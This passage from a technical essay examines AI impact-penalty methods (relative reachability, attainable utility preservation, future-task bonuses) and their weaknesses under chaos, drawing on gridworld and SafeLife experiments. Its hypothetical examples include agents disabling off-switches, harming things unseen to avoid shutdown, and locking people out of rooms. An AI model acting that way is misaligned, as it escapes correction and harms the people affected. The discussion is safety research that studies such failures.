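It is less clear that human affairs mix at all. Park calls it notoriously hard to prove that even a simplified physical system is chaotic, and nobody has proved this for politics or technology. Some events, such as the extinction of a species, have permanent effects. An action that makes such an event more likely changes the probabilities permanently, and a penalty on probabilities rightly applies to it. But an agent with a poor model of society may wrongly assume that its influence will fade.

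### A predictor with no uncertainty

Comparing probabilities helps only if the AI is uncertain about what will happen. In a deterministic world, Park points out, the tornado has a probability of either 1 or 0 given the exact state of the atmosphere and the exact motion of the wings. For a perfect predictor, the difference in probability between two actions is therefore also 1 or 0, and comparing probabilities becomes the same as comparing single histories. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that an AI's difficulty in predicting chaotic events makes their approach easier.

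How good would the predictor have to be? The comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact* contain a useful argument about this. Yudkowsky objected that an AI's answer might make somebody sneeze, and that the sneeze might prevent a hurricane. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested thinking of the hurricane as something that happens if an odd number out of a million small events happen. Changing one event always changes the result. But if the AI has a probability p of being wrong about each of n other events, changing one event moves its estimate of the hurricane's probability by only

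(1 − 2p)ⁿ

With 1,000 other events and an error rate of 1%, that is about two in a billion. The commenter wedrifid replied that this uncertainty exists only in the predictor's mind, and that in the actual universe the sneeze still decides whether a hurricane forms. Both claims are true, and they match Park's distinction between the tornado's odds and its dependence on the flap.

Physical limits make perfect prediction of the weather implausible. Park cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about two oxygen atoms colliding in a closed container. By the 56th collision, the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe has noticeably changed where the atoms meet. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth says that a person has far too few atoms to record the states of all the atoms elsewhere. The same is true of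 any computer. An agent could still predict some chaotic systems better than its designers can, and the designers would then have to decide whose probabilities the penalty should use.

### Information that survives at a distance

Wentworth's research offers a possible way to choose the variables without relying on human taste. Most facts about an object make no difference far away. A water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but somebody across the room needs only about six numbers for its position and orientation, and a few more for the lid. Wentworth calls such a summary an abstraction, and thinks impact should be measured in abstractions because people care about large objects, not "rattlings of molecules in the air".

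His "telephone theorem" is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. It applies to nested shells around an object, where information about the object reaches each shell only through the one inside it. Noise destroys some information at every step, so in the limit of many shells, only the information that each shell passes on perfectly is left. Something similar happens over time. Frictionless billiard balls soon lose all trace of their starting positions, but their total energy stays the same, so an observer who knew it at the start can still use it much later.

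A designer could then let V consist of whatever survives. In the data-centre case, this would plausibly keep regional temperatures and drop the positions of molecules, without anyone needing to know in advance that ice ages are bad. Wentworth also conjectures that many kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same summaries, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. If he is right, an AI's list would largely match a human's.

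So far this is more of a research programme than a list of variables. Wentworth explained in his AXRP interview that the theorem concerns a limit and doesn't specify how far away counts as "far". The information that survives can also depend on direction. In Filan's example, a house beams *The Simpsons* from one antenna and its residents' heart rates from another, so two distant observers receive different information about the same house. At the time of the interview, the mathematics did not yet cover agents, so the conjecture about different minds went well beyond what Wentworth had proved.

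The effects that last longest are also not always the ones that matter most. A list built only from surviving information would include a scratch on a granite kerb that may be visible for a century, but could easily omit a night of severe pain that may leave almost no trace a month later.

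## Relative reachability when no exact state recurs

Another way to repair an impact penalty is to compare what the agent could still do in the two worlds, rather than the worlds themselves. A robot may be equally able to put flowers in a vase even if the two worlds have different storms. A penalty on lost options can be unaffected by the storms, but only if the designer describes the options suitably.

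### Reachability

Reachability is a number between 0 and 1 that says how easily the agent can get from one state, x, to another state, y. Krakovna and colleagues define it as

R(x; y) = max E[ γᵣⁿ ]

Here n is the number of steps the agent needs, γᵣ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. In the undiscounted version, γᵣ is 1 and R is the agent's highest possible probability of ever reaching y, which is either 0 or 1 in a deterministic world.

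The *unreachability* measure uses a single destination, the baseline state s′ₜ:

d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

*Relative reachability* uses every state s in the set S of all possible states:

d = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

The agent calculates how much harder each state is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, then averages these losses. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

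### The box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures in a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent can push it back, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it restore the starting state.

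Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, so the agent took the short one. It scored 0 with all three baselines, on a scale where 0 means a box in the corner and 1 means the best possible behaviour. With relative reachability it scored close to 1, because a box in the corner can't be moved anywhere else, and relative reachability penalises the loss of all those other states. Krakovna described this on AXRP as a matter of degrees of irreversibility.

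In a chaotic world every action is like pushing this box, since none can bring back the exact baseline state.

Relative reachability does better in the box world because it counts the states that become unreachable. In another example from the same paper, a room contains two vases, so there are four states. The agent can reach all four while both vases are whole, but only two after breaking one, so the penalty is ½. After it breaks both, the penalty is ¾. If the pattern continues, breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − (½)ᵏ. This distinguishes one broken vase from ten, but the eleventh to the hundredth together add only about 0.001. A designer can avoid this by counting simpler goals, such as "vase 37 is whole", instead of complete states. With a hundred vases and two goals for each (whole and broken), every broken vase adds 1/200.

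### What chaos does to the sum

Suppose that the agent could reach N exact states after doing nothing and M exact states after some action, and that the two sets have no state in common. Each of the N states was reachable from the baseline and no longer is, so it adds 1 to the sum. Each of the M states adds max(0 − 1, 0), which is 0. The undiscounted penalty is

d = N/|S|

The penalty no longer depends on M. A robot that walks carefully around the vase gets a penalty of N/|S|, and so does a robot that burns the house down and leaves itself almost no options. Relative reachability has saturated, as unreachability did.

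Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that counts gains as well as losses. Here it would give smaller penalties to actions that leave fewer states within reach, because the sum becomes N + M. If a careful move leaves N states within reach and breaking the vase leaves half as many, the penalty is 2N/|S| for the careful move and only 1.5N/|S| for breaking the vase.

The starting-state baseline works a little better. Everything the agent can reach after its first action was also reachable from the start, so M matters again and breaking the vase adds to the penalty. Doing nothing also makes unreachable the states that only other actions led to, and it gets as large a penalty as a careful move.

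In the experiments, the agent learned reachability from experience. It began by treating all states as unreachable from one another, and added a link whenever it saw one state lead to another. If no state ever recurs, the agent has never seen anything follow from its current state, so it has nothing to compare.

Chaos alone doesn't guarantee that the two sets of reachable states have nothing in common. In the toy world with a single weather number, suppose the agent records w to the nearest millionth. The effect of a nudge doubles at every later step, so nudges at different times work like binary digits, and 20 steps give 2²⁰ possible totals, which is more than a million. An agent that plans perfectly can therefore reach every weather number from anywhere. The two sets are then identical, and a harmless nudge incurs no penalty. But this agent has perfect knowledge and only one number to control.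 A robot in Lyon has no such control over the air above France, so the assumption of separate sets is probably close to the truth for exact states of the real world.

Another possibility is to compare the number of states the agent can reach, regardless of which states they are. Empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, does roughly this. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can bring about. A careful move leaves that number unchanged, so empowerment stays the same even if every state is new. Breaking the vase halves the number, which reduces empowerment by one bit. Krakovna and colleagues object that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss substitutions. An agent that destroys one object and replaces it with another may be able to reach as many states as before.

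### Groups of states

When exact states don't recur, the designer can group them, with every state that has a whole vase in one group and every state that has a broken vase in another, and apply the formula to the two groups. Whatever the weather, the penalty is then 0 after a careful move, because the agent can still reach both groups, and ½ after it breaks the vase, because it can reach only one.

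Krakovna argued in 2019 that an agent in a chaotic world can preserve options even though it cannot preserve reversibility. Every action, including doing nothing, is irreversible, and each choice leads to different states. But if having a vase in the room is one of the goals that the penalty covers, breaking the vase makes that goal harder to achieve, even though the states with vases differ between branches. Krakovna expected chaos to cause no further trouble as long as irrelevant factors, such as the positions of air molecules, do not dominate the list of goals.

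That condition is hard to meet. A designer might start with the two vase groups and add 998 more, each made up of the worlds that contain one particular child who would be conceived next year if the robot stayed still. If any movement changes all of these conceptions, a careful crossing loses all 998 groups and gets a penalty of 0.998, while a careless crossing gets 0.999. If the careful crossing earns 9 points and the careless one 10, as before, β has to be above 1,000 to protect the vase but below about 9 for the robot to move at all. With only the two vase groups, any β above 2 works. People care about who is born, so the designer has to leave out some things that matter to people, as well as the air molecules.

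Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argues that nobody can choose the groups without knowing something about human preferences. In his example, a robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool, and taking it would knock in a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can reverse the change by refilling the bucket. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, reversing the change takes a lot of work. If it matters which molecules are in the bucket, the change can't be reversed. Almost any action is irreversible by some standard, so a robot that respected every standard would never move.

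In the comments, Donald Hobson suggested a test that refers only to physics. A difference counts if it has large consequences later, for instance if the water is meant for a nuclear reactor that will explode if the salts are wrong. Armstrong replied with the counterexample of bathwater from somebody's late husband, which no other water could replace even though replacing it would have no such consequences. This is a fair objection about small losses, but Hobson's test might still catch disasters.

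Krakovna agreed that the penalty needs some information about preferences, and thought this acceptable as long as it needs less information than teaching the AI human values in full would. Her rule of thumb on AXRP was to make the description as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that people value.

In a narrow setting, people can list the parts of the world that count. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring software agents, has a contract name them, such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for one of those parts, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change within agreed limits of time and cost. A payment therefore counts as a side effect, but heat from the processor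 and changes in the weather don't. A similar contract for a household robot would need the long lists of forbidden accidents that impact penalties were supposed to replace.

### Future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived almost the same measure from a different starting point. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want other things done in the same place. A broken vase, for example, is a problem if someone later asks for flowers on the table. Their method therefore gives the agent a hypothetical future task, reaching a goal state drawn at random from all possible states, and a bonus of γⁿ if it could get there in n steps.

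By itself this bonus makes the agent take away people's sushi, since nobody can do anything with sushi that somebody has eaten. The remedy is an imaginary second agent, the reference agent, which starts from the inaction baseline and heads for the same goal. The first agent earns the bonus only when both have arrived:

E[ γ^max(n, n′) ]

where n′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. If the person has eaten the sushi in the baseline, n′ is infinite for every goal that involves it, and the first agent gains nothing by saving it. In a deterministic world, the bonus that an agent loses on each goal is max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0), which is the same quantity that relative reachability adds up.

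The future-task method passed the box test and a harder puzzle in which the agent collects coins that then vanish, so every route is irreversible. With two boxes in the way, an agent rewarded only for reversibility got both stuck, while the future-task agent got neither stuck. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the bonus still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for the reversibility agent.

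Using exact states as goals also fails here when the world is chaotic. If no state is reachable from both worlds, then for every goal either n or n′ is infinite, and the agent loses the whole bonus if it does anything at all. Grouping the goals solves this but leaves a problem about chance.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that the method gives no incentive to interfere if the world is deterministic. A chaotic world can be deterministic, so the proof still holds. But it covers only an agent with no task, for which doing nothing is the best choice. As Filan pointed out on AXRP, the definition of interference doesn't rank the other choices, and an agent with a task has to pick one of those.

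As before, the person knocks over the vase one time in ten, this time while walking through the room at noon. The only future goal is a whole vase, and there is no discounting. The table gives the average bonus after noon, before multiplying by β.

| What the agent does | Person's luck unaffected by the agent | Person's luck reshuffled by any movement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Crosses carefully | 0.9 | 0.81 |
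| Crosses carefully and bars the door | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breaks the vase | 0 | 0 |

In the chaotic column, a careful crossing slightly changes the person's timing, so whether the vase survives becomes independent of whether it survives in the baseline. It survives in both cases with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Barring the door guarantees that the vase survives in the agent's world, which raises the bonus from 0.81 to 0.9. Doing nothing is still as good as any other action, consistent with the proof, but an agent that has to cross the room now has a reason to keep people out of it.

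Krakovna's preferred remedy is to compare with one specific course of events. This is awkward in a chaotic world because the comparison includes every outcome that depends on the action, even those whose probability the action doesn't change, such as the tornado in Park's example.

An agent could compare forecasts instead. Before crossing, it expects the vase to stay whole with probability 0.9 whether it crosses or not, so crossing carries no penalty. If improvements count as zero, barring the door doesn't reduce the penalty either, and breaking the vase carries a penalty of 0.9. But the agent has to make this comparison when it acts. If it waits until the afternoon and compares the actual vase with the morning's forecast, it is penalized 0.9 whenever the person has been clumsy, so it again has an incentive to bar the door. The stepwise baseline with rollouts compares forecasts at the moment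 of each action, and Krakovna had given up that baseline because of the open door.

### Whose options?

All these formulas measure only the agent's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training AI systems to care for people, criticizes the future-task method for this and contrasts that method with protecting the people the agent might harm. If a robot locks a resident out of the kitchen and keeps the key, it can still bring about every state it could before, including those with the resident in the kitchen, so its undiscounted penalty is zero. Better groups would not help, because only the resident has lost an option.

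## Attainable utility and what its experiments show

Reachability measures count states, so they saturate when no exact state recurs. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead uses reward functions, which can depend on one feature of the world, such as whether the vase is whole, without depending on how the air moves. Turner and colleagues, who proposed AUP together with the stepwise baseline, treat relative reachability as a special case in which each function rewards a single state.

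### How the penalty works

Turner and colleagues motivate their approach with the example of a factory robot that has a faulty reward function. The designers can correct the function once they notice the fault, but that is too late if the robot has already smashed an expensive machine. The robot should stay able to pursue the correct reward function, even though nobody has written it yet. They argue that it can usually do so by staying able to pursue many other goals. Smashing a machine, for example, would make the robot worse at producing every kind of widget, including the kind the designers want.

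The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on, which serve only to measure impact. For each one the agent learns a *Q-value*, Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total discounted reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best to maximize Rᵢ. The penalty adds up how far an action moves these values from where the noop would leave them:

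PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop) |

The agent divides this by the total it could attain after doing nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, noop)

Its reward for each action is then

reward − β · PENALTY / SCALE

Suppose a cleaning robot has three auxiliary functions, which reward flowers on display, a clean floor and a charged battery. The table gives invented Q-values for each.

| Action | Flowers | Clean floor | Battery | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
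|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk around the vase | 10 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 0.0075 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 15 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 0.38 |

If the careful route earns 9 points and the careless one 10, the robot walks around the vase for any β above about 2.7. The robot has no rule against breaking vases, although the flowers function is close to one.

Scaling makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant, because doubling every reward doubles both the penalty and the scale and leaves their ratio unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward does change the ratio. With a discount factor of 0.996, an extra point per step adds 250 to every Q-value. The penalty for breaking the vase is still 15.1, but the scale rises from 40 to 790, so the ratio falls from 0.38 to 0.02. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty of some mild action,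 which removes this problem. In a saturated world, though, the mild action would have nearly the same penalty as any other, so every ratio would be close to 1.

AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses so that it penalises an agent for avoiding shutdown. An agent that expects people to switch it off can attain very little afterwards, so escaping shutdown raises its Q-values for almost every auxiliary function. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise the escape. The drawback is that AUP also penalises an agent for becoming better at things in harmless ways.

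### What the averages cancel

A Q-value is an expected value, an average over everything the agent doesn't know. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 if Lyon is dry on a certain day next month, and the chance of that is 60% whether or not the robot crosses the street. The Q-value is 0.6 after either choice, so the penalty is zero. AUP averages before subtracting, like the penalties that compare probabilities.

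*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a theory paper about AI systems that accept shutdown, makes the averaging explicit. Its version of AUP first takes the expected value of each auxiliary function over the agent's beliefs about the state of the world, then compares the results.

How much cancels depends on how well the agent can forecast and steer the weather. In the toy world with one weather number, suppose an auxiliary function equals 1 if the number lies in the upper half of the circle at step 30, and 0 otherwise. An agent that cannot forecast that far expects 0.5 after any action, so the penalty is zero. An agent that forecasts perfectly and can steer the number with later nudges expects 1 after any action, so the penalty is again zero. The problem arises when an agent forecasts perfectly but has no further influence on the weather. It then expects exactly 0 or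 1 after each action. Its expectations after a harmless step and after doing nothing differ half the time, so the step gets an average penalty of 0.5.

### Turner's account of impact

Turner's more ambitious argument for AUP is that the earlier measures rest on a mistake about what impact is. Turner thinks an event has a large impact on somebody when it changes how well that person can get what they want, whereas people assume that an event has a large impact when it greatly changes the state of the world.

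In one of Turner's thought experiments, something jumbles all the stars that nobody can ever reach. The state of the universe changes enormously, but nobody is worse off. Relative reachability over exact states would still give this the maximum penalty, because every state with the old arrangement has become unreachable. Another example is a patch of yellow paint that can't be removed from a wall. Measured over exact states, it makes as many states unreachable as a ravaged landscape does, though it is clearly much less serious.

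Turner also asks readers to imagine getting a $20,000 bonus while knowing nothing about what matter is made of. The bonus would presumably feel just as big, so the feeling of impact does not seem to depend on knowing which particles or objects make up the world, even though the bonus has to change something physical.

If Turner is right, many butterfly effects are not impacts. A storm that forms over one empty stretch of ocean instead of another changes nobody's prospects. But a tornado that strikes one town instead of another ruins some people and spares others, and the people it ruins would call that an impact. Turner's account can exclude the tornado only if it also uses the averaging, under which each town's residents had the same prospects beforehand whether or not the robot crossed the street.

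Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the difference between attainable utility and reachability was smaller than Turner claimed, because a reachability measure that groups states by the features people care about would also ignore the distant stars and the paint. That seems correct, and the remaining disagreement is about who chooses the features.

Another problem is that the account is about what people can attain, while the formula's Q-values measure what the agent can attain. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes this criticism of both AUP and the future-task method. For example, locking a resident out of the kitchen hardly changes the robot's own Q-values. Turner hopes that catastrophes mostly come from an AI gaining power, and that power raises what an agent can attain under nearly any reward function. This is a reason to expect AUP to penalise a takeover,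 but a much weaker reason to expect it to penalise locking someone out of a kitchen.

### Which reward functions?

In 2019, Krakovna, Turner and Filan argued online about how to choose auxiliary functions. Krakovna objected that random reward functions would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, because most of the ways two states can differ are of that kind.

A small calculation supports this. Suppose a vase is either whole or broken, and in each case the air has a million equally likely arrangements. A random function assigns each combination of vase condition and air arrangement its own reward between 0 and 1. An agent that cannot predict the air expects the average of a million random rewards, which is very close to 0.5 whether the vase is whole or broken. The two averages typically differ by about 0.0003, so averaging removes almost all of the vase's effect on expected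 reward along with the air's.

An agent that can predict the exact arrangement expects a single random reward after each action. Two such rewards differ by a third on average, whether or not the vase breaks. Random functions over exact states therefore make the penalty far too weak if the agent predicts poorly and saturated if it predicts well. Drawing more functions does not help, since each has the same fault.

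Turner replied that outside gridworlds AUP would use reward functions over what the agent observes, such as the pixels from its camera, and a camera doesn't register molecules. Krakovna had already considered letting the agent's limited senses filter out irrelevant detail. But some things people care about, such as a poisonous gas in the room, are also hard to perceive, and limiting the agent to human senses would leave them out too.

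Turner also asked what would happen if the auxiliary set contained only one function, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on. Krakovna agreed that the objection about air molecules does not apply here, because this function was not chosen at random.

Under such a function, an agent with a discount factor of 0.996 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown at every step can expect a utility of about 200. Disabling the off-switch raises this to 250, so the penalty before scaling is 50. Crossing a street changes the weather but not the chance of shutdown, so the penalty is zero. Breaking a vase also has no penalty unless somebody might switch the agent off for it. If breaking the vase brings a 5% chance of immediate shutdown, the penalty is 10, but if the agent can break it unseen, the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for sending hurricanes over industrial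 countries, as long as they spare the agent's power supply and nobody finds out who sent them.

Filan argued that a set of reward functions amounts to a description of the world. If that description is too far from the one people care about, the penalty will either rule out every realistic action or fail to stop the harm. Filan seems to be right about vases, since the air-molecule functions fail in one of these two ways and the switched-on function doesn't stop most everyday harm.

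Turner's example counts against Filan's stronger suspicion that the description must come very close to the human one. An engineer can specify whether a machine is on without knowing what people value. That much might be enough if the only aim is to keep an AI from resisting shutdown or seizing power, but an agent that runs a copy of itself on another computer makes "on" harder to define.

Krakovna and Shah later worked out when a finer description leaves the penalty unchanged. Suppose the world contains green and blue vases, and people don't care which colour they are. A random function over the finer description may reward blue vases but not green ones, so AUP would penalise painting a vase. The penalty stays the same only if the designer defines the functions over the coarsest description that keeps every difference people value. Reachability with grouped states must meet the same condition,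 so AUP has no advantage on this point.

Krakovna suggested in the AXRP interview that even if a penalty needs information about human values, a separate low-impact term might be easier for people to interpret than one large reward function learned from human preferences. Krakovna was unsure how much this would matter.

### The noise floor

The discussion so far has assumed exact Q-values. In practice an agent has to estimate them, and the absolute value in the formula turns estimation errors into a penalty.

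Suppose the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a) by averaging n simulated futures, does the same for the noop, and the total rewards in those futures have a standard deviation of 1. Each average has variance 1/n, so the difference between them has variance 2/n. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. If the two true values are equal, the expected penalty is therefore

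√(2/n) · √(2/π) = 2 / √(πn)

For n = 100 this is 0.11. To bring it down to 0.01, the agent needs about 12,700 simulated futures for each action.

An agent can compare the noop with itself and get exactly zero, so only the other actions get this penalty. It adds up over a long detour, as the weather penalty does under the stepwise baseline, but it comes from the agent's arithmetic rather than from the weather.

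Adding auxiliary functions does not lower the floor, because absolute values cannot cancel. With 30 functions the sum is about 3.4, which is still 0.11 per function. But if the errors are independent, the average over 30 functions varies by only about 0.016 from one action to the next, so a designer could estimate the floor and subtract most of it. The errors also have little effect on the average estimate of a large change. If an action truly changes a Q-value by 0.5, the average estimate at n = 100 is still about 0.5.

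Sampling noise hides small differences. The random functions over vases and air had a spread of about 0.29 instead of 1, which makes the noise floor at n = 100 about 0.03. Breaking the vase changed their values by 0.0003, about a hundredth of that. Matching the random events in the two sets of simulations would lower the floor, but in a chaotic system the matched runs soon diverge. An agent that learns its Q-values with a neural network avoids this sampling noise, but the network introduces errors whose size is much harder to calculate.

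### Five small gridworlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small worlds, each with one side effect that a careless agent would cause. Depending on the world, the agent could push a crate into a corner for good, bump into a pacing person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for finishing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it never saw the deduction.

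Each of the 30 auxiliary functions gave every state its own random reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned the functions' Q-values over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000 and then mostly taking the action that looked best. The versions with rollouts also had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
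| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The relative reachability agent used inaction from the start as its baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains too. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for reward functions over states.

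The agent never finished the task when the penalty weight β was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could attain nothing under any auxiliary function. The penalty then equalled the scale, so finishing the task was worth 1 − β. The default β was 0.67.

The experimenters were surprised that the crate world needed only five random functions. They concluded that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others, so even an arbitrary goal can stand in for the right one. This is plausible in a grid with a few dozen states. The crate's position is part of every state, and a crate stuck in a corner puts many states out of reach, so a random function is almost certain to register the loss. But these worlds did not test Krakovna's objection, because they had nothing like air, which would add many irrelevant variables that change at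 every step.

### SafeLife

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli gave AUP a harder test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They trained AUP agents in SafeLife, whose levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. A change to one cell can therefore spread by one cell per step, so on a 26-by-26 board that wraps round at the edges, it could reach every cell within 13 steps. The agent also freezes the eight cells around it, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching.

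Many patterns, however, stay the same forever if nothing touches them. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked squares or for removing red ones. Fragile green patterns lay in between, and damaging them did not affect the reward.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many for a table of random rewards. The agent instead took random actions for 100,000 steps and used its observations to train an encoder, a neural network that compressed each view of the level into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-values for this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty on. This version of AUP averaged over the auxiliary functions and dropped the division by the scale.

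For each task, the experimenters generated four sets of eight random levels and trained about five agents on each set. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Build, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build, with random spawners | 111% | 39% |

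The last task is the most relevant here because its spawners create yellow cells at random. An agent with a simple penalty for cells that differ from the starting state wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. In the levels without spawners, that penalty had often protected the green patterns better than AUP did, though it reduced the agent's reward.

The results depended heavily on the settings. On the easier building task, an agent with one auxiliary function earned about 31 points, while one with four earned about 10 and one with eight earned almost nothing. The gridworld experiments had shown the opposite trend, and Turner and colleagues could not explain the change. The penalty was an average over the auxiliary functions, so the drop in reward did not come simply from adding up more terms. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward to 12 points, and at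 5 the agent stopped moving.

The source of the auxiliary reward mattered too. When the experimenters replaced the encoder with a random projection of the picture, side effects fell by 48% in the levels with spawners but only slightly elsewhere. Unlike the random projection, the encoder had learned something about how the levels vary. This fits Filan's view that the choice of functions brings in a description of the world, although here the description came from a neural network, and nobody specified what mattered. The experimenters also ran the final test on the agents' training levels, and the appendices to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* suggest that performance varied with the random set of levels.

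### Does SafeLife test the objection?

To calculate the side-effect score, the evaluator runs a copy of the starting level without the agent for the same number of steps, then finds the smallest rearrangement that would turn one level's green cells into the other's. In *SafeLife 1.0*, moving a cell by one square counts as about 0.2, by five squares as about 0.76, and adding or removing a cell as 1. An agent that leaves every green pattern alone scores zero, and disturbing a pattern usually adds about 4.

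To handle chaos, *SafeLife 1.0* compares averages instead of single boards. It runs each level for another 1,000 steps and records how often each cell is alive. Two histories of the same spawner then have similar averages, even if their boards never match. With 1,000 samples, two undisturbed histories still differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. This noise floor shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so it would be about 32% with 100 samples and 1% with 100,000.

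The scoring method allows for the butterfly effect, but the 2020 experiments barely test the objection based on it. Three of the four tasks had no spawners, and their green patterns stayed put unless the agent disturbed them. The score covered only green cells, so the agent's effects on the random yellow ones did not count. Most importantly, a careful agent could finish its work without touching anything of value. The objection concerns a world in which even a careful agent changes who is born and who dies, and SafeLife has no equivalent of this.

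The task with spawners does show something narrower but useful. A penalty based on expected values kept working despite random changes that made a penalty on changed cells fail, as the averaging argument predicts.

The experiments do not show that AUP would keep working for an agent with better foresight. The agents used a discount factor of 0.97, so rewards more than a hundred steps away counted for less than a twentieth of their value. They also relied on a fixed neural network, trained for a million steps, that could hardly have tracked the effects of a single changed cell through a chaotic region. AUP's success with a crude model is compatible with Arbital's warning that such a penalty may saturate once the model improves.

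A theorem in the same appendices shows where chaos would enter. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another in k steps and back again in k steps, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then no reward function's attainable total can differ between the two states by more than

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.97 and k = 3, the limit is about 2.9 out of a possible 33. This is why AUP lets an agent push a crate aside and put it back later. In a chaotic world the agent can never return to exactly the same state, so k is infinite, the limit rises to 33 for every action, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The limit has to hold for every possible reward function, including those that reward one arrangement of air molecules, so a well-chosen function might still change very little. But the designer then has to get the guarantee from the choice of function rather than from reversibility.

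Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has since generalised the penalty from Q-values to any numerical scores a group of overseers gives an action, and tested it on software tasks and games. A direct test of the objection would need a world where chaos rearranges the valued things themselves, for example by moving the green patterns whenever the agent takes a step. The experimenters could then improve the agent's forecasts in stages and see whether the penalty for a careful step rises toward the penalty for a destructive one.

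## Counting only foreseeable effects

Someone who takes a new route to work may change which children are born next year, yet nobody blames them for what those children do. Krakovna gave this example in 2019 and observed that people hold each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. An impact penalty could likewise be limited to the effects of an AI's actions that are easy to predict.

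Turner doubted that this habit reflects a real difference in responsibility. In Turner's example, someone causes a small forest fire in California in one of five ways, from lighting it to setting off a butterfly effect that ends in a fire. In each case, the fire happens if and only if the person acts. Turner guessed that the cases feel different only because people are unsure what their actions will lead to. A person who knew everything and still chose the action that ended in a fire would have nobody else to blame.

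For agents that predict imperfectly, Turner also suggested comparing how likely an effect is with and without the action. Suppose the forest has a 1% chance of burning this summer if the person stays at home. This figure, like the others, is invented.

| What the person does | Chance of a fire | Compared with staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Lights the fire | 100% | 100 times |
| Persuades somebody to light it | 80% | 80 times |
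| Carelessly incites somebody | 5% | 5 times |
| Starts a complicated chain of events | 1.5% | 1.5 times |
| Disturbs the air | 1% | No change |

By this measure, responsibility decreases gradually down the list and reaches zero only for the butterfly effect. But the figures depend on what the person knows, so somebody who could calculate the path of the disturbed air would put 100% in the last row.

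### Three meanings of "foreseeable"

The proposal depends on what "foreseeable" means, and there are at least three candidates:

- Outcome test: an effect counts if the agent predicts that this particular outcome will follow.
- Odds test: an effect counts if the agent predicts that its action will change the probability of the outcome.
- Observer test: an effect counts if a reasonable, attentive person would have predicted that change in probability.

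Yudkowsky objects in the Arbital article that an agent might then be free to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Suppose the poison reaches a town of a million people and raises each resident's risk of death by one in 10,000. The agent expects about 100 deaths, but for any given resident it predicts survival and will almost certainly be right. Under the outcome test, it therefore gets no penalty for any of the deaths. Under the odds test, the million small increases in risk add up to 100 expected deaths, and the penalty can reflect all of them.

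The outcome test can work for a large town if the designer counts "at least 50 residents die" as an outcome, because the agent can predict that with near certainty. But if the poison reaches only ten people and raises each one's risk of death by one percentage point, there is a 90% chance that it kills nobody. The agent then predicts no deaths however the designer describes the outcome, even though a hundred such releases would kill about ten people.

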